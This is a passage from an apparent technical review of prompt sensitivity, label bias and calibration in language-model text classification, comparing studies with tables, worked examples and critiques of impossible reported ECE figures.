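The four groups fall in the same order in both columns, so greater distance goes with greater loss. But four groups are very few, and across individual instructions the relation was weak (p = 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05). Distance may partly explain the loss, but it would be a poor way to predict whether a particular new instruction will work.

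### Training a model to ignore the wording

If different hidden states cause the different answers, training that pulls them together should help. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase a sample of training instructions. They then placed a soft prompt before each input, a short series of trainable vectors that correspond to no actual words, and left the model's own weights unchanged. The training minimised

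loss = prediction error + λ × divergence between wordings

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The divergence compares the probabilities that a model gives under a paraphrase with those it gives under the original instruction. Suppose one wording gives "complaint" 0.9 and "question" 0.1, and the other gives 0.6 and 0.4. The label is the same both times, but the divergence is about 0.23, so the training still pushes the two towards each other.

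On BIG-bench tasks with unseen instructions, Alpaca-7B rose from 42.9% to 46.6% and Flan-T5-3B from 51.9% to 53.7%. The gap between seen and unseen instructions shrank from 4.7 to 1.3 points for Alpaca and from 4.2 to 2.2 for Flan-T5. The soft prompt barely improved performance without the divergence term. Fine-tuning all the weights on the same paraphrases lowered performance, to 42.3% for Flan-T5-3B.

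Newer results are less encouraging for penalties of this kind. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four base models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from held-out tasks, following the T0 design. One of their methods, PPCL, also penalises differences between the probabilities under two wordings. For both Llama models, it reduced those differences more than any other method on the kinds of task used in training, but the advantage disappeared on new tasks. Training on many templates without the penalty usually worked as well or better.

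When Sadrieh and Štefánik put every template's wording of an example into the same training step, the updates from different wordings pulled 57–64% of the model's weights in opposite directions and partly cancelled out. Using only one template per step avoided this and, compared with training on one template per dataset, raised the worst template's score from 0.21 to 0.36 on Llama3.2-1B and from 0.31 to 0.45 on Qwen3-0.6B. With every method, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40–57% of performance.

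Those scores measure how many words the model's answer shares, in order, with the expected answer. A correct answer in an unexpected form therefore scores lower, so part of the remaining gap may come from format. The templates also include structural changes, which makes the test harder than one with simple paraphrases.

### Prompts that never state the task

Many studies of prompt sensitivity use prompts that contain no instruction and instead give the model a sentence to complete, a style that GPT-3's developers introduced for base models. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that such prompts cause much of the reported instability. One of their examples puts "All in all, the film was" after a film review. A model might well continue with "a delight", which is a sensible reply but contains neither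 "positive" nor "negative".

Pecher and colleagues compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and, in most cases, listed the labels, such as "Classify the sentiment expressed in the sentence. Choose one of the following: negative; positive." They tested the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-2-13B on SST-2, AG News and MMLU. They scored each answer both by comparing the probabilities of the label tokens and by searching the written answer for exactly one label.

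The table shows mean accuracy and standard deviation across ten prompts for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test and scoring | Base, minimal | Base, instruction | Instruct, minimal | Instruct, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, label probabilities | 43.6 ± 14.4 | 57.0 ± 0.6 | 51.2 ± 20.7 | 68.9 ± 0.7 |
| SST-2, written answer | 4.1 ± 3.6 | 72.7 ± 21.3 | 14.2 ± 15.4 | 91.3 ± 1.3 |
| AG News, written answer | 3.5 ± 6.8 | 50.8 ± 9.4 | 8.6 ± 14.2 | 68.0 ± 5.2 |

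The clearest support for the argument comes from MMLU, where replacing minimal prompts with proper instructions cut the instruct model's standard deviation from 20.7 to 0.7 points and raised its accuracy by nearly 18 points. The model would have seemed highly unstable if it had been tested only with minimal prompts.

The table also gives evidence on whether instruction tuning improves stability, which Sun and colleagues could not test. With clear instructions on SST-2, the accuracy of written answers had a standard deviation of 21.3 points for the base model and only 1.3 for the instruct model, though Pecher and colleagues acknowledge that the instruct model may have been tuned on SST-2. But for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B on the same test, tuning raised the standard deviation from 10.4 to 19.5 points, even as it raised mean accuracy from 64.3% to 71.1%.

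Clear instructions don't always help either. When Pecher and colleagues used label probabilities on SST-2, the Llama-3.2 base model scored 82.6 ± 5.1 with minimal prompts and 77.6 ± 11.9 with instructions. On AG News, all three base models did worse with instructions.

To find out why minimal prompts are unstable, Pecher and colleagues looked at the probabilities the models assigned to the labels. On SST-2, the Llama-3.1 base model gave "negative" and "positive" a combined probability of about 2.5% with minimal prompts and 53% with instructions. On AG News, the four labels together received only 0.055% with minimal prompts. The team considers decisions based on such small probabilities more or less random. Prompts that gave the labels more probability tended to score better, with a correlation of 0.757 for Llama-3.1, 0.532 for Llama-3.2 and 0.337 for Llama-2.

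"Random" is too strong a word, because a label's rank among the permitted answers can evidently be informative even when nearly all the probability lies elsewhere. On AG News, which has four classes, the minimal prompts that gave the labels above-average probability reached 75% accuracy, though that probability was only about 0.0002 per label. The corresponding instruction prompts gave each label about 0.10 and reached 66%. Label probability is therefore more useful for comparing prompts of the same style than for comparing different styles.

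Pecher and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier (a probe) on the hidden states at each layer. In the middle layers, the probe did well with either kind of prompt, apart from some trouble with Llama-2 and MMLU. They conclude that the model can do the task whatever the prompt, and that vague prompts cause trouble only near the output. However, the probe learned from labelled examples, so its success shows that the information is present, but not that the model would use it unaided. The probe's accuracy fell almost to chance in the last layers. This is hard to accept as reported, because a model computes its label scores from the last hidden state by a nearly linear step, so wherever those scores give the right label, a linear classifier could too.

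Labelled examples helped minimal prompts greatly. With two examples per class, the Llama-3.1 instruct model's standard deviation on MMLU fell from 20.7 to 2.4 points. The examples made almost no difference on SST-2 and AG News when prompts already contained instructions.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering*, a much larger study by Xie, Liang and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion. It analysed 132,000 prompt variants and found that those with higher average performance also performed more consistently, and that explicit directions about what to do contributed to this. The pattern is partly arithmetic, since accuracy near 100% has little room to vary.

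The students' instructions in Sun and colleagues' study stated the task, as did the 30 task descriptions that Errica and colleagues used, so vague prompts can't explain either study's results.

### Correct answers that the scoring misses

Even with a clear prompt, an experimenter can mistake a change in the form of an answer for a change in the answer itself. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven instruct models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and compared conventional scoring with scoring by a second language model. The conventional scoring used the likelihood of each option for multiple-choice questions and fixed matching rules for written answers. The second model acted as a judge. It received the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

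On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the mean was 0.90 and the standard deviation 0.005, so almost all of the apparent instability in accuracy came from the conventional scoring. (Hua and colleagues report a range of 0.17 with the judge, which is impossible with such a small standard deviation over 12 templates. They presumably meant 0.017.)

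Conventional scoring also made the ranking of models depend more on the template. A rank correlation of 1 means that two templates put the models in the same order. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between templates was 0.30 with conventional scoring and 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA, a set of much harder science questions, it was 0.15 with conventional scoring and only 0.50 with the judge. Careful rules can do as well as a judge. On mathematics problems, where the rules recognised equivalent expressions, the correlations were 0.96 with both.

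Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *My Answer is C* how likelihood scoring can go wrong. The method usually compares the probabilities of the option letters at the first token of the reply. If the model opens with "Sure" instead of a letter, those probabilities are weak evidence of the option it goes on to choose. Wang and colleagues had six instruct models write full answers and trained a classifier to identify the option each answer chose. The classifier was 99% accurate on survey questions.

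On MMLU, the first token and the written answer disagreed 51.4% of the time for Llama2-7b-Chat but only 10.2% for Mistral-7b v0.2. The Llama model's accuracy was 41.0% when scored by its written answers and 34.9% when scored by the first token. The mismatch was over 60% on survey questions about public issues, partly because the model often refused to give an opinion. Including an example of the answer format in the prompt could also distort the first token. When the example was "Answer: C", Llama2-70b's first token favoured C about 85% of the time, although its written answers were more evenly spread.

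In a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested whether written answers are also more stable. They added typos to MMLU questions, swapped words in them and reordered the answer options, then measured the entropy of each model's answers in bits, where 0 means the answer never changed.

| Model | Mismatch | Word swaps: first token / written | Option order: first token / written |
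|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7b | 10.2% | 0.25 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.52 |
| Llama2 13b | 35.3% | 0.48 / 0.26 | 0.96 / 0.62 |
| Llama2 7b | 51.4% | 0.55 / 0.32 | 1.04 / 0.68 |
| Gemma 7b | 56.8% | 0.53 / 0.32 | 0.87 / 0.56 |

Written answers were clearly steadier in the three models with a high mismatch. In Mistral, which usually starts its answer with the letter, as asked, the choice of method hardly mattered. No model's written answers were perfectly stable. An entropy of 0.56 is about what results when one answer in eight differs from the rest.

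In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) found that written answers were *less* stable than probability scoring in all eight open models they tested, which seems to contradict this. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across prompt formats was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with probabilities. But they counted a written answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly after some tidying, whereas Wang and colleagues used a classifier that could identify the answer in a full sentence. Their prompts also contained two solved examples, which probably made the models more likely to start with the label, making the probabilities more meaningful. Either method can make a model look less stable than it is when its replies aren't in the form the scoring assumes.

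A shop that sorts new messages can't simply adopt the judge used by Hua and colleagues, because that judge needs the correct answer. But the shop can benefit from a better parser, because a message goes to the wrong place when the software fails to recognise the model's reply, just as it does when the model makes a real mistake.

### The instability that remains in the model

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring. They had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The results support the conclusion for average accuracy, but much less for individual answers. The table shows how often a question got the same verdict, right or wrong, under every template.

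| Benchmark | Model | Same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (science facts) | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA | Gemma-2 | 52% |

Across all six, the answers to 27% of the questions changed between right and wrong at least once. On ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of only half a point, the figure was 14%. People marked the answers, so scoring can't explain these changes. A question counts as changed if just one of the 12 templates gives a different result, so any two templates would disagree less often than these figures suggest, but the count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another.

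Rewording an instruction can raise scores on some texts and lower them on others, and these changes can cancel out in the average. Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), splits the variation in scores for individual examples into its sources. The interaction between template and example accounted for 54% of the variation on average, and for more than 70% on two tasks, natural language inference and judging word senses. A wording that helps with one text may therefore hurt with another, and few templates are best or worst for every text. Choosing the prompt with the highest average accuracy can't remove this kind of instability. However, a training method that resolves conflicts between wordings when it updates the weights nearly halved the variation on individual examples in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy.

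Models from 2025 show the same effect on a smaller scale. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. For each kind of alteration, they took the worst version and measured how far accuracy fell. Paraphrases by GPT-4o lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.9 for Llama3.3-70b, but by 5.7 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Typos, odd spacing and other changes to words lowered it more, by 6.5 points for Claude and 9.3 for GPT-5. The paraphrases may have had less effect because a language model wrote them in standard, tidy English.

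Romanou and colleagues also divided the variance in correctness into one part for differences between questions and another for differences between versions of the same question:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

If a model answers a question correctly under a share *p* of the versions, the variance within that question is *p*(1 − *p*). Two random versions differ in correctness with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so doubling the average within-question variance gives the expected rate of disagreement. Within-question variance made up roughly half of the total for most open models and over a quarter for Claude and GPT-5. A model that is right 90% of the time has a total variance of 0.09. If a quarter of that, 0.0225, lies within questions, two versions would disagree on 4.5% of the questions. Such a rate is an upper limit for the effect of the prompt,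 because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once and couldn't separate out random variation.

No experiment has varied models, prompts and scoring together on a large enough scale to measure how much each contributes to the instability, but the evidence supports a rough division. When accuracy swings by tens of points, the most likely causes are a prompt that never states the task or scoring that misses correct answers. The experimenter can fix both. After that, rewording the prompt usually still shifts accuracy by a few points and changes a larger share of the labels. Most of this remaining variation comes from the model, and it matters especially to researchers who use the labels as data.

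Most of the performance loss that Sun and colleagues found probably also comes from the model. Their prompts were clear, and they report that scoring by probability gave the same accuracy as matching the written answer in most cases. Flan-T5 and T0 learned to answer with short labels, so a mismatch at the first token is unlikely. But Alpaca was trained on more conversational replies, so scoring may have contributed to its collapse on multi-class tasks.

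### Making labels less sensitive to format

Seleznyov and colleagues mainly set out to compare remedies. They used 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks and changed only the format of the prompt, such as capitalization, separators, spacing and whether the options had letters or numbers. They did not vary the label names, which Yousefiramandi and Cooney's patent experiments address. They measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of ten formats, and their baseline was a prompt with two solved examples.

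Batch calibration gave the best results among the methods that need no training. It adjusts the score of each label *y* for a text *x* by subtracting the label's average score over a batch of texts:

adjusted score = ln p(y | x) − average of ln p(y | x′) over all texts x′ in the batch

If a format makes the model favour "complaint" for every message, the average for "complaint" rises, and subtracting that average cancels the effect. Batch calibration raised average accuracy in all eight open models and significantly reduced the spread in six. It needs no labelled data and adds almost no computation. However, it assumes that the classes are about equally common. When 90% of a shop's messages are complaints, a high average for that label is correct, and subtracting it makes the predictions worse. In a test with one class at 90%, batch calibration dropped from second place among the five methods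 to third, behind the uncorrected baseline.

Fine-tuning on varied formats with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, gave much higher accuracy than the other methods but significantly reduced the spread in only one of eight models. This agrees with the modest effect of extra wordings in the FLAN experiments. Averaging the probabilities from several formats reduced the spread in four models but lowered accuracy, because a single bad format could distort the average.

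Seleznyov and colleagues also ran ten of the tasks on two much larger models. The average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. They conclude that size improves robustness, but the Flan-T5 results showed no such benefit up to 11 billion parameters. The two large models also differ from the small ones in their training, so size may not be the only reason for the smaller spread. On some tasks, even the large models had a spread of 8 to 10 points.

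Since users of such models often can't see the probabilities, the team asked for a label under several formats and took the most common answer, so a bad format contributed only one vote. This reduced the spread in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task, and the averages fell to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with no loss of accuracy. It requires a separate run of the model for every format in the vote.

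## A preference for certain labels, measured on 279 tasks

Batch calibration narrowed the spread across formats by cancelling a model's average preference for each label. This preference is easiest to see when there is no text to classify. Suppose a user asks a model whether a film review is positive or negative but leaves the review blank. With no evidence for either answer, the model should give each a probability of 0.50. If it answers "positive" 70% of the time, it has a label bias, which will also determine how it labels some real reviews.

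The size and direction of the bias depend on the prompt. Rewording the prompt or changing its examples can shift the bias from one label to another, which changes the predicted labels of borderline texts. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) measured label bias in ten models on 279 tasks. They found that instruction tuning made the predicted labels less biased but often made the probabilities more biased.

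### Where the preference comes from

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, traced much of GPT-3's instability to label bias. Their figures are dated, but most later work builds on their method. They found that GPT-3 favoured the label most common among the examples in the prompt, and also the label of the last example. After three positive examples and then a negative one, the 2.7-billion-parameter version classified nearly 90% of film comments as negative, although the test set was balanced. This preference for the last label helps explain why reordering the examples could cut accuracy almost to chance. GPT-3 also favoured labels that are common words in ordinary text. On a topic dataset with 14 equally frequent classes, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

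Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, distinguished three types of label bias:

- Vanilla-label bias is a preference for a label's name, whatever the prompt contains.
- Context-label bias comes from the prompt, including its template and the choice and order of its examples.
- Domain-label bias comes from the vocabulary typical of the texts.

They were the first to describe domain-label bias. When they gave the base model GPT-J random English words, it had no preference between "hate" and "neutral". When they drew the random words from a set of tweets for hate speech detection, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the two classes were nearly balanced. Similarly, in messages to a shop, words such as "refund" and "parcel" might push a model towards "complaint" even when a customer is thanking the shop for a quick refund.

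### Contextual calibration, step by step

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration. The experimenter keeps the prompt as it is but replaces the text to be classified with a content-free input, such as "N/A", and reads the label probabilities. With one negative and one positive example in the prompt, GPT-3 rated "N/A" 61.8% positive. To get a steadier estimate, the team averaged over "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a masked word. They then divided each label's probability for a real text *x* by its content-free probability and chose the label with the highest result:

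score(y) = p(y | x) / p(y | content-free input)

Take the model that rates a blank review 70% positive, and a real review that it rates 60% positive.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Blank review | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Real review | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Real divided by blank | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The label changes to negative because the model gave "positive" a lower probability for the review than for a blank input. With two labels, the correction amounts to moving the threshold for "positive" from 0.50 to 0.70. For one GPT-3 prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that the best threshold was 0.68, which gave 94% accuracy.

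The gains on GPT-3 were large where the uncorrected model did badly. On AG News with four examples, the correction raised the largest version's mean accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% and cut the standard deviation across sets of examples from 10.9 to 1.3 points. On SST-2 with eight examples, where accuracy was already 95.6%, it made almost no difference.

The method's weakness is that "N/A" has some content. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", they match, so the model leans towards "yes". The correction therefore penalises "yes" for every real pair. To avoid this, their method averages over real texts. Fei and colleagues instead used random words from the unlabelled test texts, in sequences of average length, so that the estimate would include domain-label bias. On three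 tweet datasets with eight examples, this domain-context calibration raised GPT-3's macro F1 from 47.4 to 61.8, compared with 49.8 for contextual calibration.

### Measuring bias by its outcomes

A gain in accuracy doesn't reveal how much bias a model had or how much is left. Fei and colleagues had measured bias from the probabilities a model gives to dummy inputs, but their correction uses those same probabilities, so the measure can't be used to test the correction. Reif and Schwartz looked at outcomes on real texts instead. They computed accuracy separately for each class and took the relative standard deviation (RSD):

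RSD = standard deviation of the class accuracies / overall accuracy

If a model labels 96% of positive reviews correctly but only 24% of negative ones, and the classes are equally common, its overall accuracy is 0.60, the standard deviation of the two class accuracies is 0.36, and the RSD is 0.6. A model that is equally accurate on both classes has an RSD of 0, and one that always gives the same label has an RSD of 1. With four equal classes, a model that always gives the same label has an RSD of 1.73, so an average over tasks with different numbers of classes is hard to interpret, although 197 of the 279 tasks have only two.

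Their second measure, BiasScore, does use label probabilities, but takes them from 32 real texts set aside for each task. It averages the probabilities within each true class and then across classes, so that a common class is not mistaken for a bias. The score is half the sum of the absolute differences between these averages and an even split, so averages of 0.70 and 0.30 give 0.20.

The tasks came from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of datasets with written instructions, and covered sentiment, topics, toxic language and multiple-choice questions. Reif and Schwartz tested the base and instruct versions of five models from 2023: Llama-2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, and Falcon 7B and 40B. With zero or two examples, RSD was at least 0.6 for all the Llama-2 models and around 0.9 for the base versions. Eight examples lowered it considerably, but sixteen lowered it little further.

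The table compares base and instruct versions given eight examples, with scores averaged over five sets of examples. The last column gives the standard deviation of F1 across those sets.

| Model | Macro F1 | RSD | BiasScore | Spread of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.470 → 0.571 | 0.69 → 0.42 | 0.077 → 0.141 | 0.088 → 0.059 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.540 → 0.592 | 0.55 → 0.40 | 0.088 → 0.134 | 0.069 → 0.058 |
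| Mistral 7B | 0.601 → 0.607 | 0.43 → 0.39 | 0.064 → 0.085 | 0.092 → 0.059 |

In all three pairs, the instruct version performed more evenly across classes and depended less on which examples the prompt contained. This is evidence that instruction tuning improves at least one kind of stability. But the Llama-2 results probably overstate the benefit. As Reif and Schwartz point out, Meta tuned the chat versions on the FLAN collection, about a fifth of which comes from Super-NaturalInstructions. Mistral's RSD fell by only 0.04, although its base version was also less biased to begin with.

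BiasScore rose in all three pairs even though RSD fell, but a higher BiasScore after tuning can go with better labels. For example, a base model that gave every review a probability of 0.55 for "positive" would have a BiasScore of only 0.05, but its RSD would be 1 because it would label every review positive. An instruct model that was always 99% confident and correctly labeled 95% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones would have an RSD of only 0.15. Its BiasScore would be 0.12, because each wrong "positive" would put almost all the probability on that label. The higher BiasScore does suggest that some of the remaining mistakes are very confident.

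Bias and poor performance tended to occur together. For the Llama-2 7B base model, the worst set of examples for each task gave an average F1 of 0.355 and an RSD of 1.08, and the best set gave 0.565 and 0.38. F1 and RSD had a correlation of −0.74 across sets. Part of this correlation comes from the definition of RSD, which divides by accuracy.

An uneven mix of labels among the examples mattered less than the GPT-3 results suggest. On the two-class tasks, it had little effect until at least seven of the eight examples had the same label. Using neutral labels such as A and B didn't remove the bias. The bias was usually lower on the 18 tasks with interchangeable labels, but instruct models with eight or more examples were often more biased on these than on the full set of tasks.

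### Corrections on instruct models

Contextual calibration, which had greatly helped GPT-3, made the instruct models in this study less accurate and more biased. Domain-context calibration helped when the prompt had few or no examples, but mostly failed on instruct models when the prompt had eight or more. Fine-tuning with LoRA on 16 labelled texts raised F1 and lowered RSD but increased BiasScore.

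Reif and Schwartz suspect that instruct models rarely see "N/A" or strings of random words during tuning, so their response to such inputs may say little about their response to real texts. They therefore estimated the bias from the labelled examples already in the prompt. If those examples stayed in place, the model could simply copy their labels, so the method, leave-one-out calibration, works as follows:

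1. Remove one of the eight examples and have the model label its text, with the other seven still in the prompt.
2. Record the label probabilities and repeat this for each example.
3. Average the probabilities within each true class, and then average across the classes.
4. Divide the probabilities for new texts by the result, as in contextual calibration.

Averaging within each class first matters when the classes have different numbers of examples. Suppose the model gives "positive" an average of 0.90 on six positive examples and 0.50 on two negative ones. A plain average over all eight is 0.80, which overstates the bias. Averaging the two class averages gives 0.70.

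With eight or sixteen examples, leave-one-out calibration clearly outperformed both older corrections in F1 and in both measures of bias. It came close to LoRA in F1 and left less bias, while using much less compute. But considerable differences between classes remained, and the method can't be used for zero-shot classification because it needs examples.

Contextual calibration is also risky on newer models. *Task Calibration* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) applied it, with no examples in the prompt, to the instruct models Mistral-7B v0.3 and Phi-3-mini on four datasets of sentiment, offensive language and hate speech. Calibration lowered accuracy in seven of the eight cases and left it unchanged in the other. The paper's own correction pairs the text with a statement, such as "the text expresses hate speech", and favours a label that the pair makes more likely than either part does alone.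 On one hate speech dataset, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 55.2% to 70.9%.

The preference for certain labels is a particular problem when the distinctions between labels are fine. Zhao, Yang and Chen (2025), in *Debiasing the Fine-Grained Classification Task in LLMs with Bias-Aware PEFT*, found that Gemma 2 9B gave "anger" and "joy" much higher scores than "pessimism" and "anticipation". Contextual calibration lowered F1 in 17 of their 25 combinations of model and dataset. Fine-tuning part of one middle layer, with an added penalty for uneven label scores, worked better but requires labelled data.

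Contextual calibration can fail completely when labels are long. It divides each label's score by the label's probability on a blank text, and a long label's probability is so tiny that dividing by it inflates the score. In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) added the opening passage of a Dickens novel to a list of sentiment labels. Llama 3.1 8B gave the passage a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴ as the sentiment of a product review, and contextual calibration raised that to 0.99. On eight ordinary datasets, contextual calibration cut the model's average F1 from 54.2 to 15.4. Taking the geometric mean of each label's token probabilities before dividing raised F1 to 63.5, although it did worse than no calibration on the two datasets with the fewest classes.

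*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) is the most recent comparison of base and instruct models. It tested six pairs from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Falcon 3 families on yes-or-no, inference and multiple-choice questions, where each answer was correct equally often. The instruct models were generally less biased, and for Llama 3.1 8B this held on all ten datasets. On a set of simple reading questions, the base model gave its most common answer about 91% of the time and was right on 59.0% of questions, while the instruct model gave its most common answer about 63% of the time and was right on 86.6%.

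Instruct models have less bias, so correcting it helps them less. Bhatt and Ivanova's method subtracts each answer's average log-probability over 100 labelled questions, with equal numbers for each answer. On the reading questions, it added 28.9 points to the base model's accuracy but only 2.1 to the instruct model's. A correction estimated under one prompt kept at least 80% of its benefit under another in only about one case in ten, so someone who rewords an instruction should estimate the bias again.

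All these methods need the label probabilities, and none of these newer experiments tested a leading commercial model.

### Calibrated labels can still be overconfident

The word "calibration" has a different meaning here than in "expected calibration error". Zhao and colleagues compare their method to zeroing a weighing scale before use and explicitly distinguish this from matching confidence to accuracy. Work on label bias mostly uses the word in their sense and judges a correction by accuracy or F1. Exceptions include *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026), which describes a trained calibrator that lowers ECE.

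For two labels, the difference is easy to see in the log-odds, the logarithm of one label's probability divided by the other's. With the biased model from the first example, contextual calibration gives

corrected log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(0.70 / 0.30)

where *p* is the probability of "positive". The correction subtracts the same number for every text. An overconfident model typically has log-odds too far from zero on both sides, and subtracting a constant can't bring both sides closer to zero. Temperature scaling can, because it divides instead.

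Suppose this model labels 100 reviews, which fall into three groups.

| Reviews | Before: label and confidence | Before: accuracy | After: label and confidence | After: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Positive, 0.98 | 80% | Positive, 0.955 | 80% |
| 20 | Positive, 0.60 | 40% | Negative, 0.61 | 60% |
| 40 | Negative, 0.90 | 80% | Negative, 0.955 | 80% |

The correction changes the label of the 20 borderline reviews, which raises overall accuracy from 72% to 76%. ECE falls only from 0.152 to 0.125. On the other 80 reviews, the model is now 95.5% confident but still right only 80% of the time. For the 40 it already labelled negative, overconfidence has grown from 0.10 to 0.155.

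In experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, one correction improved the labels Llama 3.1 8B chose but barely changed its calibration. Adjusting for label length alone gave an average F1 of 54.7 and an ECE of 0.135. Also dividing by the content-free probabilities raised F1 to 63.5, with an ECE of 0.133.

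## Flan-T5 on seven classification datasets with little training data

A correction can improve a model's labels but leave its confidence almost as inflated as before, so an experiment has to measure both. In *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured both for an instruction-tuned model when only a few dozen labelled texts were available. They concluded that the model was miscalibrated however they used those texts. Some of their ECE figures are mathematically impossible, so the conclusion has to rest on their other measures.

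### Four methods and fifty labelled texts

Li and colleagues compared four ways of using Flan-T5-large, a model with about 780 million parameters. The first two, zero-shot classification and in-context learning, leave its weights unchanged. The third is instruction-format fine-tuning on the zero-shot prompt. The fourth combines the second and third by including labelled examples in the prompts both during and after training. They used 50 labelled texts per dataset for training, or 800 for Manifestos, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

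Each cell of the table gives the performance score in per cent (accuracy or an F1 score, depending on the dataset), followed by the reported ECE.

| Dataset | Task | Zero-shot | In-context learning | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment, two labels | 94.7 / 0.907 | 95.2 / 0.915 | 95.6 / 0.941 | 95.6 / 0.945 |
| RTE | Inference, two labels | 86.6 / 0.809 | 88.5 / 0.815 | 88.8 / 0.842 | 88.6 / 0.876 |
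| ANLI | Inference, three labels | 52.3 / 0.356 | 52.2 / 0.351 | 61.6 / 0.316 | 63.9 / 0.280 |
| SST-5 | Sentiment, five labels | 42.0 / 0.142 | 37.6 / 0.183 | 46.3 / 0.403 | 47.1 / 0.360 |
| NLU++ | Intents of customers' messages | 29.2 / 0.231 | 40.1 / 0.129 | 80.0 / 0.011 | 80.8 / 0.002 |
| Manifestos | Policy area of a sentence | 14.5 / 0.432 | 13.0 / 0.476 | 35.8 / 0.201 | 37.6 / 0.214 |
| Hate Speech | Hate, neutral or support | 37.1 / 0.318 | 40.1 / 0.271 | 58.0 / 0.354 | 59.5 / 0.193 |

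Fine-tuning made almost no difference to the scores on SST-2 and RTE. On the other five datasets, fine-tuning with examples scored from 10 points (SST-5) to 41 points (NLU++) higher than in-context learning. Adding examples without training helped much less. It clearly raised the score on NLU++ but lowered it on SST-5 by more than four points.

In-context learning markedly reduced ECE only on NLU++ and Hate Speech. That result may depend on the number of examples in the prompt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, found that calibration first worsened and then improved as they added examples.

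Li and colleagues call a model well calibrated if its ECE is below 0.2. This is a lenient standard, because a model that is 95% confident in every label and right 76% of the time would meet it. Even so, zero-shot classification met this standard on only one dataset, SST-5.

### ECE figures above the possible maximum

On SST-2, the zero-shot model had 94.67% accuracy and a reported ECE of 0.907. Overconfidence can't explain an ECE that high, because at that accuracy it can add at most 0.053.

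Underconfidence can't produce it either. When the probabilities of two labels add up to 1, the predicted label always has at least 0.50. The largest possible error therefore comes from a model that is 50% confident whenever it is right and 100% confident whenever it is wrong:

maximum ECE = 0.5 × accuracy + 1 × (1 − accuracy)

For SST-2 this gives a maximum of 0.527. For RTE, where zero-shot accuracy was 86.64%, the maximum is 0.567, but the reported ECE is 0.809. All eight ECE figures for these two datasets are above their maximum.

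The lower limit of 0.50 would not apply if the confidences were raw token probabilities, with the remainder going to words that aren't labels. But an ECE of 0.915 with in-context learning on SST-2 would then require the model to give its chosen label a probability of about 0.10 or less, on average, for at least 86% of the texts. The NLL, computed from the same probabilities, would be at least 2, whereas the reported NLL is 0.135.

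Li and colleagues give the standard formula for ECE, with ten bins, but nothing in their appendices explains the figures. The description of their code, which still carries the paper's earlier title, *On Task Performance and Model Calibration with Supervised and Self-Ensembled In-Context Learning* (2023), covers settings and commands but does not define the metric. The cause is therefore unknown. The paper does make a related mistake in saying that a smaller ECE means a more confident prediction, when the opposite is true for an overconfident model.

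The ECE figures for the other datasets are possible, because the gap between confidence and accuracy can be larger with three or more labels. But if the same calculation produced them, they may contain the same error, and it would be unwise to rely on any of them until someone recomputes them from the model's outputs.

The near-perfect ECE of 0.002 on NLU++ also needs care, because it evidently doesn't describe the same decisions as the F1 score of 80.8%. If 19% of the labels had been wrong, each wrong label would have added at least 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the total before averaging, and NLL would have been at least 0.13, but it was 0.084. A message in NLU++ can have several intents, and F1 gives no credit for intents that a model correctly leaves out. ECE and NLL may well include them, and thousands of these easy decisions would make both numbers very small.

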